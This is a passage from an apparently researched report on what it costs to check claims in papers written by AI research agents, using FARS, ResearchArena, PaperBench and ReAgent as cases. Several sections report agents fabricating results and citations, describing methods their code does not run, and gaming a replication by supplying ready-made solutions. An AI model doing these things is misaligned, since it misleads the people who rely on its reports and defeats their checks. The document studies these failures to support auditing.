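Such a test is hard to shorten because each dataset's score requires a trained model. Using fewer test examples saves almost nothing when nearly all the compute goes into training. Shorter training runs are risky because the ranking of two methods can change late in training, as it did with the optimizers. Trying fewer learning rates brings back the problem of badly tuned baselines.

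Leaving out datasets can also change the result. The Well tested four baselines, two of them U-nets, which process a field as an image at several scales, and two of them Fourier neural operators, which work with its frequencies. The better U-net's error was 33 times lower than the standard Fourier operator's on one dataset of scattered sound waves and 60 times higher on another. Ohana and colleagues examined whether the way the models handle the edges of the simulated region could explain the results, but found no clear pattern.

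According to the paper's text, the U-nets won nine of the 17 experiments and the Fourier models won eight, but the model errors reported in its table give 11 and six. A checker who drew three of the experiments at random would find that the Fourier models won at least two of them 27% of the time using the table's count, or 45% using the text's.

Results on only a few datasets are also weak statistical evidence. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five. If a method wins on all five of five datasets, a test that treats each dataset as one observation gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also describe testing each dataset separately, with a correction for the number of tests, and accepting a method only if it improves on all of them. This works better for a handful of datasets but becomes very strict for a large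 collection.

One way to save compute is to do the training in advance. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of TPU time to train every architecture in a fixed list, so anyone comparing methods of searching that list can now look up the scores. It has no scores for architectures outside the list.

The wording of a claim can save more compute. If an agent claims that its architecture wins on every dataset in The Well, a checker can test one dataset at a time and stop as soon as the architecture clearly loses. Each dataset takes 60 hours for five learning rates, so refuting the claim may take only 60 of the 960 hours needed to confirm it. If the agent claims to win on most of the datasets, the checker must find at least eight losses or ties to reject the claim for certain.

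### Where fewer test items are enough

Benchmarks that test a trained model with questions are much easier to shorten. Hugging Face compares the savings researchers have achieved while keeping model rankings nearly the same.

| Type of benchmark | What the checker runs for each item | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | One answer | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent benchmark | A long series of actions, with tools | 2 to 3.5 times |
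| Training benchmark | One or more training runs | About 1, meaning no saving |

The large savings come from work on HELM, a collection of tests for language models. In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute needed to run HELM by up to 200 times with little change in the ranking of models. Their procedure, another form of sequential stopping, first tests a new model on a small sample of questions to estimate its rank. It stops there if the model clearly ranks low, and uses larger samples only for models near the top.

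Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 selected questions could stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a model that gets 70% right, 100 questions drawn at random give a standard error of 4.6 points, whereas the selected ones predict the full score to within about 2 points, according to Hugging Face. An error of 2 points is small enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but too large to check a claimed gain of 1 point.

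Agent benchmarks leave less room for cutting tasks because they start with dozens or hundreds instead of thousands. Each task can also take many steps, and the result depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it provides about an agent's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve and less than 0.05 for one that 95% solve.

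The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and gave more reliable rankings than random samples of the same size. But it needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four out of 65. Agent benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that the median agent's failure rate was 27.2% on SWE-bench Verified but 76.7% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results.

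Repeating runs can easily cost more than running fewer tasks saves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine agent benchmarks, cost about $40,000 with a single run of each configuration. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would raise this to about $320,000. Cutting the number of tasks to a third would lower that to roughly $107,000, still more than twice the original cost.

Removing tasks from a benchmark also distorts agents' rankings less than their scores. In Ndzomga's tests, the best methods for choosing a subset of tasks ordered at least 90% of pairs of agents correctly when predicting results for an unfamiliar scaffold. Their score predictions were much worse, explaining only 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the scaffold was familiar. A checker could use such a subset to test whether agent A beats agent B, but would need the full benchmark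 to test whether A leads by 2 points.

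## FARS: 166 agent-written papers at about $1,120 each

The cost ratio also depends on what the agent spent to produce a claim, and few developers publish the full amount. One of the most complete figures is for the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which the company Analemma ran in public in early 2026. FARS wrote 166 machine-learning papers for about $186,000, or about $1,120 each.

### From a research direction to a paper

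Analemma gave FARS nine broad research directions, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and allowed it to go beyond them, which it did in 94 of the 166 papers. Separate agents handled four stages and passed on their work through a shared workspace:

1. Ideation: an agent develops a research direction into a hypothesis.
2. Planning: an agent turns the hypothesis into a list of experiments.
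3. Experimentation: an agent writes the code and requests the model, number of GPUs and training configuration it needs. The platform runs the job, saves each finished result and can resume after a failure.
4. Writing: one agent links each central claim to the experiments that support it, and another drafts the paper from those links and checks its numbers against the saved results.

The run began on 12 February, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes a tool for supervising such systems. It lasted 417 hours on a cluster of 160 GPUs. Because many projects ran at once, FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average, even though one experiment could take days. Analemma released all the papers, including weak ones and negative results, along with their code and logs.

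### What the $186,000 paid for

The total includes fees for the GPU cluster and 21.6 billion model tokens, about 130 million per paper. It covers only the run, not the work of building FARS or the later human reviews. Dividing the total by the number of finished papers correctly includes the cost of abandoned projects in the cost per paper. There may have been many of these, since the identifiers of the finished papers go up to at least 328.

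Analemma gives only a combined cost for GPUs and tokens. If it paid for all 160 GPUs throughout the run, it paid for 66,720 GPU-hours, or about 400 per paper. Even if the tokens were free, that works out to at most $2.79 per GPU-hour. This is far below the Amazon list price of $6.88 per H100-hour quoted in *AIProver* (2026), so Analemma must have had a much lower rate, used cheaper GPUs or paid for only some of the hours.

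The price of tokens depends heavily on caching, because providers charge much less for text that a model has already processed. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes agents that translate research mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, reports 14.8 billion tokens worth $13,681 at list prices, an average of $0.93 per million. The table applies this and other prices to FARS.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Tokens | Left for GPUs | Implied price per GPU-hour |
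|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10,800 | $175,200 | $2.63 |
| $0.93 | $20,000 | $166,000 | $2.49 |
| $2.00 | $43,200 | $142,800 | $2.14 |
| $4.00 | $86,400 | $99,600 | $1.49 |

GPUs probably accounted for most of the bill, perhaps 75 to 90%. Tokens would have had to cost about $4.30 per million to make up half of it, which is a high price for an agent that repeatedly rereads its own files.

Some deep checks would fit within a budget of 400 GPU-hours per paper. The optimizer study's final search for AdamW settings on its smallest model used an estimated 27 H100-hours. If the FARS cluster's GPUs were as fast as H100s, the cost ratio would be about 0.07.

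### Other published prices

The best-known older price is about $15 a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives $10 to $15 for the first version of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which started from a code template supplied by people. A full run, which can produce several papers, also used eight H100s for about 12 hours. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), seven manuscripts cost $42, or $6 each. The testers also worked 25 hours, about 3.5 hours per manuscript, which adds $70 to each at $20 an hour.

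Reported costs for running The AI Scientist-v2 range from about $2 to $25. *MLR-Bench* (2025) ran it with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at an average cost of $1.88. *NanoResearch* (2026) reports $3.75 for model calls and $2.29 for GPU time, while a blog post, *AI Scientist-v2*, gives $15 to $20 for experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $5 for the writing. The amount of searching may explain part of the difference. *The AI Scientist-v2* allows up to 15 hours per paper, but the runs in the *NanoResearch* comparison averaged less than two hours.

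Several systems from 2026 are also inexpensive. NanoResearch cost $4.16 per topic at first and $1.43 by the third round, once it could reuse skills and memories from earlier projects. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) estimates $8 to $16 in model calls per run. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports $65 per paper, mostly for model calls, but it revises existing papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had ordinary coding agents write 117 papers for about $1,000 in total.

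| System | Price | What the price buys |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | $10–15 | A paper developed from a code template |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | $2–25 | One run, with different models and amounts of searching |
| NanoResearch | $1.43–4.16 | One topic, including GPU time at $2 an hour |
| AI-Supervisor | $8–16 | Model calls for one run |
| ResearchArena (Zhang and colleagues) | About $9 | A paper written by a general coding agent |
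| AppliedScientist | $65 | Five rounds of revision of an existing paper |
| FARS | $1,120 | A finished paper's share of the whole run, GPUs and tokens included |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their papers were roughly 100 times cheaper than those from FARS, based on an early figure of $104,000 for about 100 FARS papers. Much of that difference may come from their use of flat-rate subscriptions, which their project page lists at $100 to $200 per agent. These don't cover the GPU used for experiments. The mathematicians' agents in *Beyond the Library* also ran on subscriptions, which cost about $1,200 for usage worth $13,681 at list prices. At the same ratio, ResearchArena's $9 per paper would be about $100 at list prices.

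The split between GPU and token costs also depends on the kind of research. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an agent for computational materials science that used about 970 GPU-hours on one project. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $2,400, while the tokens cost at most a few tens of dollars. AppliedScientist has almost the opposite split, with only nine GPU-hours per paper.

Some published examples were also selected from a larger output. Before submitting three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop, its developers picked the most promising results by hand at every stage. They acknowledge that producing the discarded papers too would have raised the total cost.

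A checker therefore can't use one system's price as the generation cost for another. The full evaluation on The Well, at $2,400, costs about twice as much as an average FARS paper but 160 times as much as a $15 paper.

### What 55 reviewers found

Analemma recruited volunteers to review the FARS papers between 21 March and 12 April 2026. It selected 88 of 583 applicants, all with reviewing experience, and 55 of them submitted at least one review. After removing two invalid reviews, Analemma had 282 reviews of 140 papers. Of the 166 FARS papers, 26 had no reviews, 45 had one, 48 had two and 47 had three.

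The reviewers had access to each paper's code, experiment logs and raw outputs, and Analemma required them to check its claims against these files. They rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. Under the guidelines, reviewers were not to penalise short papers and were to treat a well-tested negative result as a contribution. Even so, the average rating was 3.17 and no rating was higher than 6. Only 16 papers averaged 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. The 140 reviewed papers cost about $157,000 to produce, or nearly $10,000 for each paper that averaged 6.

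The audit covered eight failure modes. Reviewers could describe a problem as an ordinary weakness or flag it as an integrity violation. The guidelines reserved flags for deception or contradictions with the underlying files. The table shows how many reviews described each failure mode, and how many of those also contained a flag.

| Failure mode | Example | Reviews | With a formal flag |
|---|---|---|---|
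| Flawed experimental design | Unequal compute, or unfavourable runs left out | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Poor language or reasoning | Confident statements without evidence | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | The code runs a different model from the one described | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | Numbers that contradict the logs or appear in no file | 21 | 16 |
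| Invented citations | A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | A proof with an unjustified step | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | An established result presented as new | 5 | 1 |

Formal flags appeared in 47 reviews (16.7%) and affected 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). Reviewers described at least one failure mode in 124 reviews (44%). The 44% is less certain because Analemma used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to sort the reviewers' comments into categories.

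The flags also give some idea of how much a single review can miss. Since 47 flags fell on 39 papers, at least 31 papers had only one flag. Some of these had only one reviewer, but others had a second who examined the same files and raised no formal objection. In those cases, either the reviewer who flagged the paper was too strict or the other overlooked something.

Reviewers chose papers that matched their interests, so the 27.9% doesn't come from a random sample. If every flag and every pass was correct, the share for all 166 papers is between 23%, if none of the 26 unreviewed papers had a violation, and 39%, if all of them did. The company that built FARS also organised the study. Reviewers used a language model for about three-quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish and summarise.

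The reviewers read the record of the experiments and did not have to rerun them. They criticised the experiments or evaluation in 93% of reviews, including 47% that mentioned too few datasets or domains and 30% that mentioned weak baselines.

Analemma reports no reviewing hours, so the table estimates what the reviews would have cost if the reviewers had been paid.

| Assumed time and pay per review | All 282 reviews | Per reviewed paper | Cost ratio r |
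|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours at $50 an hour | $28,200 | $201 | 0.18 |
| 4 hours at $75 an hour | $84,600 | $604 | 0.54 |
| 6 hours at $100 an hour | $169,200 | $1,209 | 1.1 |

This first-pass check used almost no compute, but skilled labour could have made it as expensive as producing the papers. Automated audits can reduce the labour but may introduce different errors.

### The Cap-and-Spill speed-up

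One FARS paper, "Cap-and-Spill", attracted attention online for a claimed improvement to mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, often on other GPUs. The paper's method is for use with CUDA graphs, which save time by recording GPU operations and replaying them. Replaying requires fixed-size buffers, so the simple approach reserves room for the worst case. In the paper's example, the worst case is 43 tokens per expert, but most of that space is usually empty. Cap-and-Spill first sends 16 tokens per expert, enough for about 99% of cases, then sends any overflow in a second pass.

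Lei Mao, an engineer, argues in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* (2026) that this can't save any communication. The second pass also needs a fixed buffer, which must have room for the remaining 27 tokens to cover the worst case. The two passes together then send 16 + 27 = 43 token slots, as many as before.

Mao gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the released code and his objections and asked it to explain the speed-up. Its analysis found three defects in the baseline:

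| Operation | Baseline | Cap-and-Spill |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses to synchronise the processor and GPU | 17 | 4 |
| New GPU memory allocated per call | 2.75 MB | None |
| Extra copies within GPU memory per call | 2 × 2.75 MB | None |
| Data exchanged between GPUs | 2.75 MB | 2 × 1.05 MB |

The first three rows are unrelated to splitting the transfer into two passes, and a programmer could remove the same overhead from the baseline. The last row shows a saving of about 24%, but the second pass in the code has room for only 16 tokens instead of 27. The two passes can therefore carry only 32 tokens per expert, and in the worst case the program would silently drop the other 11.

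The analysis attributes the entire speed-up to the three defects. That seems slightly too strong, since the smaller transfer may also have saved some time. But that saving wouldn't be legitimate either, because a correct program has to deliver every token.

Mao's arithmetic is convincing if the implementation needs fixed buffers for the worst case. The account of the code is less certain, because it is one engineer's reading and he prompted the language model with his own criticisms, which may have influenced its answer. He accepts the reported timings as real and doesn't mention rerunning anything. A proper test would remove the three defects from the baseline, enlarge the second buffer to 27 tokens and time both versions again. This would probably take little GPU time, since it measures communication without training a model.

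### Scores before and after opening the workspace

Mao became suspicious while reading the manuscript but needed the code to look for an explanation. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues compared reviews of manuscripts alone with reviews that also covered the code, logs and results. They had three coding agents each write three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, 117 papers in all. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, scored the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its workspace, and the researchers also inspected all the papers themselves.

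| Agent | Manuscript score | Score with workspace | Papers with any mismatch | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 | 72% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 13% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 100% | 72% |

A mismatch means the reported results differ from the saved ones, or the described method or settings differ from the code. Zhang and colleagues report lower headline rates (31% for Claude Code, 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code) because they count only papers with both kinds of mismatch. Adding the papers with only one kind, from the table on their project page, brings the total to 72 of 117.

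The drop in scores is weaker evidence than these mismatches because the reviewers changed as well as the information they were given. Codex gave papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.7, a much larger difference than the 0.4 to 0.9 point drop in the table. A cleaner experiment would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the workspace.

There are other reasons to distrust the manuscript scores. On 200 human-written conference submissions, the Stanford reviewer separated accepted from rejected papers by only 0.25 points on average, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. It also gave 165 FARS papers an average of 5.00, while Analemma's volunteers gave the 140 papers they reviewed an average of 3.23.

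Papers that match their files can still have too little evidence. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers underpowered, for example because they used a single small dataset or one seed. More compute did not fix this. When the researchers repeated Codex's GPU projects on eight H100s instead of one older GPU, the average score with the workspace fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

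## Rebuilding a paper from its text: PaperBench and the most expensive kind of check

The reviewers of the FARS and ResearchArena papers worked from the files the agents left behind. A checker can instead ignore those files, write new code from the paper's description and see whether the results match. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could do this with 20 papers and published most of the costs.

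### The task and the bill

The 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected the papers for special presentation. Each agent received a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but wasn't allowed to look at their code. It had up to 12 hours and one A10, a modest GPU, to write its own code and a script that runs all the experiments. Starace and colleagues then ran this script on a clean machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

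PaperBench uses 8,316 grading criteria, written with the papers' authors. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. An agent's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model, o3-mini, did the grading. It agreed fairly well with human graders (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The larger o1 reached 0.84 but would have cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

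The table adds up the cost of one attempt by an agent using o1, with Hugging Face's price of $1.50 per A10-hour.

| Item | Per paper | 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $400 | $8,000 |
| Automated grading | $66 | $1,320 |
| 12 hours on an A10 | $18 | $360 |
| Total | $484 | $9,680 |

Hugging Face estimates that running all of PaperBench costs about $9,500, or $475 for each of its 20 papers. If an agent-written paper cost as much to rebuild, the ratio of checking cost to production cost would be 0.43 for an average FARS paper and 32 for a paper that cost $15 to produce. The estimate excludes preparing the grading criteria, which took several weeks per paper.

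GPU time makes up less than 4% of the total because the agents did very little training. Their finished scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, and most models often stopped early after concluding that they had finished or could not solve a problem. The $484 therefore paid for an attempt that usually fell far short of a complete rebuild, which would also need GPU time for all the training in the original experiments.

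### What the code-only version leaves out

Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the grader reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. This removes the need for a GPU and cuts grading to $10 per paper. They expect attempts to take half as long, so the cost falls to about $210 per paper, or $4,200 for the set.

The code-only version doesn't test whether the program works or whether its results match the paper. An o1 agent scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was 0.48, so one explains only about 23% of the variation in the other. If a paper claims that method A beats baseline B by 2 points, a code-only check can show that both methods can be programmed from the description, but not that A beats B by 2 points. Researchers comparing agents on a small budget may still find it useful.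 *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of Code-Dev and capped the standard agents at one hour.

### Starting from all, most or none of the code

Rerunning the original code costs far less. *CORE-Bench* (2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, an agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software, run the right scripts and answer questions about the output. According to Hugging Face, one pass through the 45 test papers costs $2 to $510, or 4 cents to $11 per paper.

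AutoExperiment, the benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), falls between the two. Its developers took four papers that other researchers had already replicated and removed 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the code. The agent has to rewrite the missing functions so that the experiments give their original results. With GPT-4o, an attempt took about 11 minutes, including running the experiment.

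| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun supplied code | The code and data produce the reported number | A wrong number, missing files or a software conflict |
| Rewrite removed functions | The description is good enough to restore those functions | An unclear description or the agent's own bug |
| Rebuild from the text | The result does not depend on the original code | A false claim, an omitted detail, too little compute or the agent's own bug |

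A rerun also repeats any mistake in the code, so the baseline in the Cap-and-Spill paper would be just as slow the second time. Rewriting one function leaves the data processing and the baseline's settings unchanged, so any mistakes there remain. A full rebuild can expose such mistakes.

### How well agents replicate papers in 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in PaperBench's main experiment, 21.0%. People with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. These scores date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

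In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) created 310 tasks from 100 papers by removing one results figure at a time. An agent has an hour and one-seventh of an H200 GPU to recreate the figure by running real experiments, on a smaller scale if necessary. The researchers trained a small model, Faraday, to direct OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which ran on GPT-5.5. They compared this pair with Codex alone and with Claude Opus 4.8, giving each eight attempts per task.

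Faraday outperformed both on 60% of the 68 tasks from scientific fields outside its training, and on 73% of the tasks it had trained on. These percentages compare agents and don't measure how many claims an agent could confirm, because a language model graded each attempt on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The grader's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (rank correlation 0.19). Two experts agreed with each other only slightly better (0.30), though Falck and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks on which two automated graders disagreed.

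The GPU time for one attempt should cost less than a dollar, excluding model calls. Full-scale experiments need far more GPU time. For a separate test on eight papers, Falck and colleagues allowed up to eight GPUs for eight hours to recreate a single figure, about 450 times as many GPU-hours. The one-hour version often tests a smaller form of the claim, and the result may not match the one at full scale. The optimizers' speed-ups, for example, shrank as the models grew.

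All the agents scored lower on newer papers, and lowest on those about language models. Falck and colleagues suspect that the agents had seen less about newer papers in training and that newer experiments are harder to scale down. Agents may therefore do worse at checking new agent-written papers than their average scores suggest.

Other work reports higher success on narrower tasks. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on four papers without the authors' code, three times each, and completed all 12 attempts. But an attempt counted as complete if the agent met a recorded list of targets under the system's own checks, and two of the papers needed only a laptop. *RECLAIM* (2026) is closer to an audit. Agents get the paper, its released files and a fixed allowance of H100 time to reproduce a stated result, and an auditor grades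 the outcome. The benchmark reports the success rate and the combined cost of tokens and GPU time.

Agents have improved most at rerunning supplied code. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 at high effort solved 33% of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks, for about $100. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of that benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20. On their corrected version, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and the next four solved 97%. Agents would probably do worse on papers in general, because the tasks come from Code Ocean, a site for runnable research code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that already reproduce.

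Agents can also save labour on less carefully prepared code. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, which took about twice as long without an agent. The agent needed no help in 19 of 25 sessions. But the experiment had no independently verified answers, so it measured speed and not correctness.

### When the checker is at fault

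The CORE-Bench results also show that a failure often comes from the checker. The benchmark's developers had confirmed that the original code worked, so a failed attempt is weak evidence against the paper. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of an error, but 68% of the time when they abandoned the original implementation and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. The software around the model made a bigger difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with Codex and 51% with another agent program.

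Suppose 70% of the results a checker examines are sound, and an agent wrongly "reproduces" 10% of the unsound ones. If the agent reproduces 95% of the sound results, a result it fails to reproduce has only an 11% chance of being sound. If it reproduces 68% of them, that chance is 45%. A failed rebuild is then a reason to look more closely, but not enough to reject the claim. Falck and colleagues take the same view of Faraday's failures, including some on results they were confident were sound.

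A successful rebuild can be misleading too. One of the removed figures shows whether skills that an agent learned by exploring help it with new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, including solutions to the new tasks, so the program never had to learn the skills. A checker who compared only the two figures could have counted this as a successful replication.

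### Repeated attempts and shared logs

Repeating a rebuild helps if the failures are independent. In the example with a 68% success rate, three failures in a row would leave a 10% chance that the result is sound, compared with 45% after one. But an agent may fail for the same reason every time. Hugging Face cites a benchmark on which agents solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of being solved in every run, agents would have solved fewer than 2% of them all eight times. They must have solved some tasks very reliably and others hardly ever. Using a different model for the second attempt may be more informative than rerunning the first.

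Some results vary a lot between attempts. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover published findings, Claude Code averaged 60 points out of 100 on one task, with a standard deviation of 25 over three trials.

Repeating evaluations is expensive, however. A single pass through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine models and nine benchmarks takes 21,730 attempts at about $1.84 each, or about $40,000 in total. Running it eight times would cost about $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent.

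Sharing logs could reduce this cost. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run much the same evaluation, then publish only an average score. If four organisations each spent $40,000 on the same models and benchmarks and published the outcome of every task, together they would have four of the eight repeats. This works only if they use the same agent software and settings and record both. Hugging Face promotes a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever.

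The same approach could work for checking papers, where a second checker could add new seeds instead of repeating the first checker's runs. But few research agents leave suitable records. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of systems release code but only 38% release seeds and traces of their runs. A checker also needs to repeat at least some runs to confirm that the shared logs are genuine.

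### What cheaper models save

Model calls accounted for most of the PaperBench bill, so falling token prices might soon make rebuilding inexpensive. *ReproBAIT* (2026) can help test this because it separates the costs of model calls and GPU time for 72 attempts by agents to rebuild three biological AI tools. The table shows averages over the three tools, with GPU time at $1.62 an hour.

| Model | Tokens | GPU time | Total | GPU share |
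|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $22.45 | $13.61 | $36.06 | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | $10.12 | $12.31 | $22.43 | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 | $6.65 | $14.15 | $20.80 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.07 | $2.89 | $4.96 | 58% |
| All models | $10.32 | $10.74 | $21.06 | 51% |

Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Qwen3.8 cuts the token bill by 70% but slightly raises the cost of GPU time, so the total falls by 42%. For the average attempt, a tenfold drop in token prices would reduce the cost from $21.06 to $11.77, and free tokens would reduce it to $10.74. The same tenfold drop would cut the PaperBench bill from $484 to about $65 per paper, because those agents used little GPU time.

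GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be an exception, since both of its bills are low. The GPU charge includes setting up and shutting down the machine, so an agent that works faster can lower it without changing the experiments. But a low bill can also mean the agent did less. *ReproBAIT* labels this model's six attempts at one of the tools "structure-lookup", and they may not have been genuine rebuilds. A checker should therefore divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. A $5 attempt that works one time in ten costs $50 per success, whereas a $36 attempt that works nine times in ten costs $40.

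Tokens make up an even smaller share of the cost when the checker wants a reliable comparison as well as working code. The earlier example of five seeds for each method and 20 tuning trials for the baseline requires 30 training runs. If each run takes an hour at the *ReproBAIT* price, the runs add about $49 to the average attempt, for a total of $70. Free tokens would save only 15% of that total, and nothing on the $2,400 evaluation of an architecture on The Well, which is all GPU time.

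## Checking code, logs and numbers before rerunning anything

Rebuilding a paper from its text can cost hundreds of dollars, and a failed rebuild may be due to the checker's own mistakes. If the agent has left its code, logs and saved results, a checker can start by comparing them with the paper, as the volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers did by hand. Language models can now do much of this work, but their usefulness depends on how many faults they miss and how often they raise false alarms.

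### ReAgent on 188 repositories

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) present ReAgent, a set of language-model agents that compare a research report with its code. They tested it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published models. They could audit only 96 of the 188 repositories that AutoSOTA's developers had released. Of the rest, 79 lacked a dataset or trained weights, 10 lacked source code and 3 lacked a report.

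ReAgent starts with a static stage, which runs no code. It turns each claim into a structured record of the dataset, metric, settings and reported result. It then finds the code behind the claim and looks for discrepancies, such as a missing component or a different hyperparameter value. In the dynamic stage, ReAgent runs the experiments and compares the output with the reported numbers. It may repair file paths and software settings but may not change the method. Only the static stage reliably uses little compute, since the dynamic stage uses as much as the experiments require.

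To establish the correct answers, three Claude models searched for possible problems and three of the researchers verified them. The researchers also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. They found that the text and code differed in 28 of the 96 repositories. The most common problems were implementations that differed substantially from the description (10 cases) and leakage of test data or labels (7). Only one repository had results typed directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset.

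The reported numbers came out again in 33 repositories, and 25 passed both tests. The other cells of the table follow from these totals.

| | Numbers reproduced | Numbers not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Text and code differ | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

In the eight repositories that reproduced their numbers despite a mismatch, the score is real but the paper's explanation of it is wrong. For example, a program that leaks test labels into training will give the same inflated score every time it runs. Shen and colleagues describe a repository with this kind of mismatch, which estimates how much a treatment helps each individual. According to its report, the error fell from 0.1829 to 0.1539 because the model was given each person's estimated probability of being treated as an extra input. The code used a different technique. Rerunning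 it could confirm the lower error but not the explanation. ReAgent's static stage caught the mismatch in seven of the eight repositories.

The text and code differed in 24% of the repositories whose numbers were reproduced and 32% of those whose numbers were not. That gap could easily be due to chance, so reproducing a number is weak evidence that the description is right.

Failing to reproduce a number does not prove a claim false. ReAgent could not complete a run for 23 repositories. In another case, the reported image-quality score was 32.24, but ReAgent could run only the evaluation stage and got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained weights contained a web page. ReAgent correctly labelled this result "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

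### How often the auditor is wrong

A checker who wants to use such an audit to decide which papers deserve a deep check needs two figures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty items that the audit flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. Shen and colleagues give ReAgent's static stage a recall of 82.14% and an accuracy of 78.13%, from which we can work out the specificity:

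1. A recall of 82.14% means that ReAgent flagged 23 of the 28 repositories with a mismatch and missed five.
2. An accuracy of 78.13% means that 75 of its 96 verdicts were right.
3. Subtracting the 23 correct flags leaves 52 correct passes among the 68 sound repositories.

The specificity is therefore 52/68, or about 76%, with 16 false alarms. Both rates are uncertain because the sample is small, with 95% intervals of about 64 to 92% for sensitivity and 65 to 85% for specificity.

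The same arithmetic works for the two auditors that Shen and colleagues used for comparison.

| Auditor | Flagged, of 28 with a mismatch | Flagged, of 68 without | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 68% | 31% | 42% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 100% | 3% | 31% |

Static-Audit had perfect recall only because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. A checker who relied on it could skip only two deep checks. Codex did no better than chance, since it flagged sound repositories as often as faulty ones. All three auditors used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the differences between them come from the instructions and the software around it.

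The comparison is a little unfair to Static-Audit, which Shen and colleagues adapted from an auditor built by Luo and colleagues. That auditor looks for methodological faults such as leakage and selective reporting, but most mismatches between text and code are not faults of that kind. It raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects in its original test, compared with 97% here, so an auditor's error rates may not carry over to different material.

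The meaning of a flag also depends on how common the faults are. If a share π of papers have a mismatch, the probability that a flagged paper has one is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The table applies ReAgent's rates to three values of π. The middle row is the share that Shen and colleagues found.

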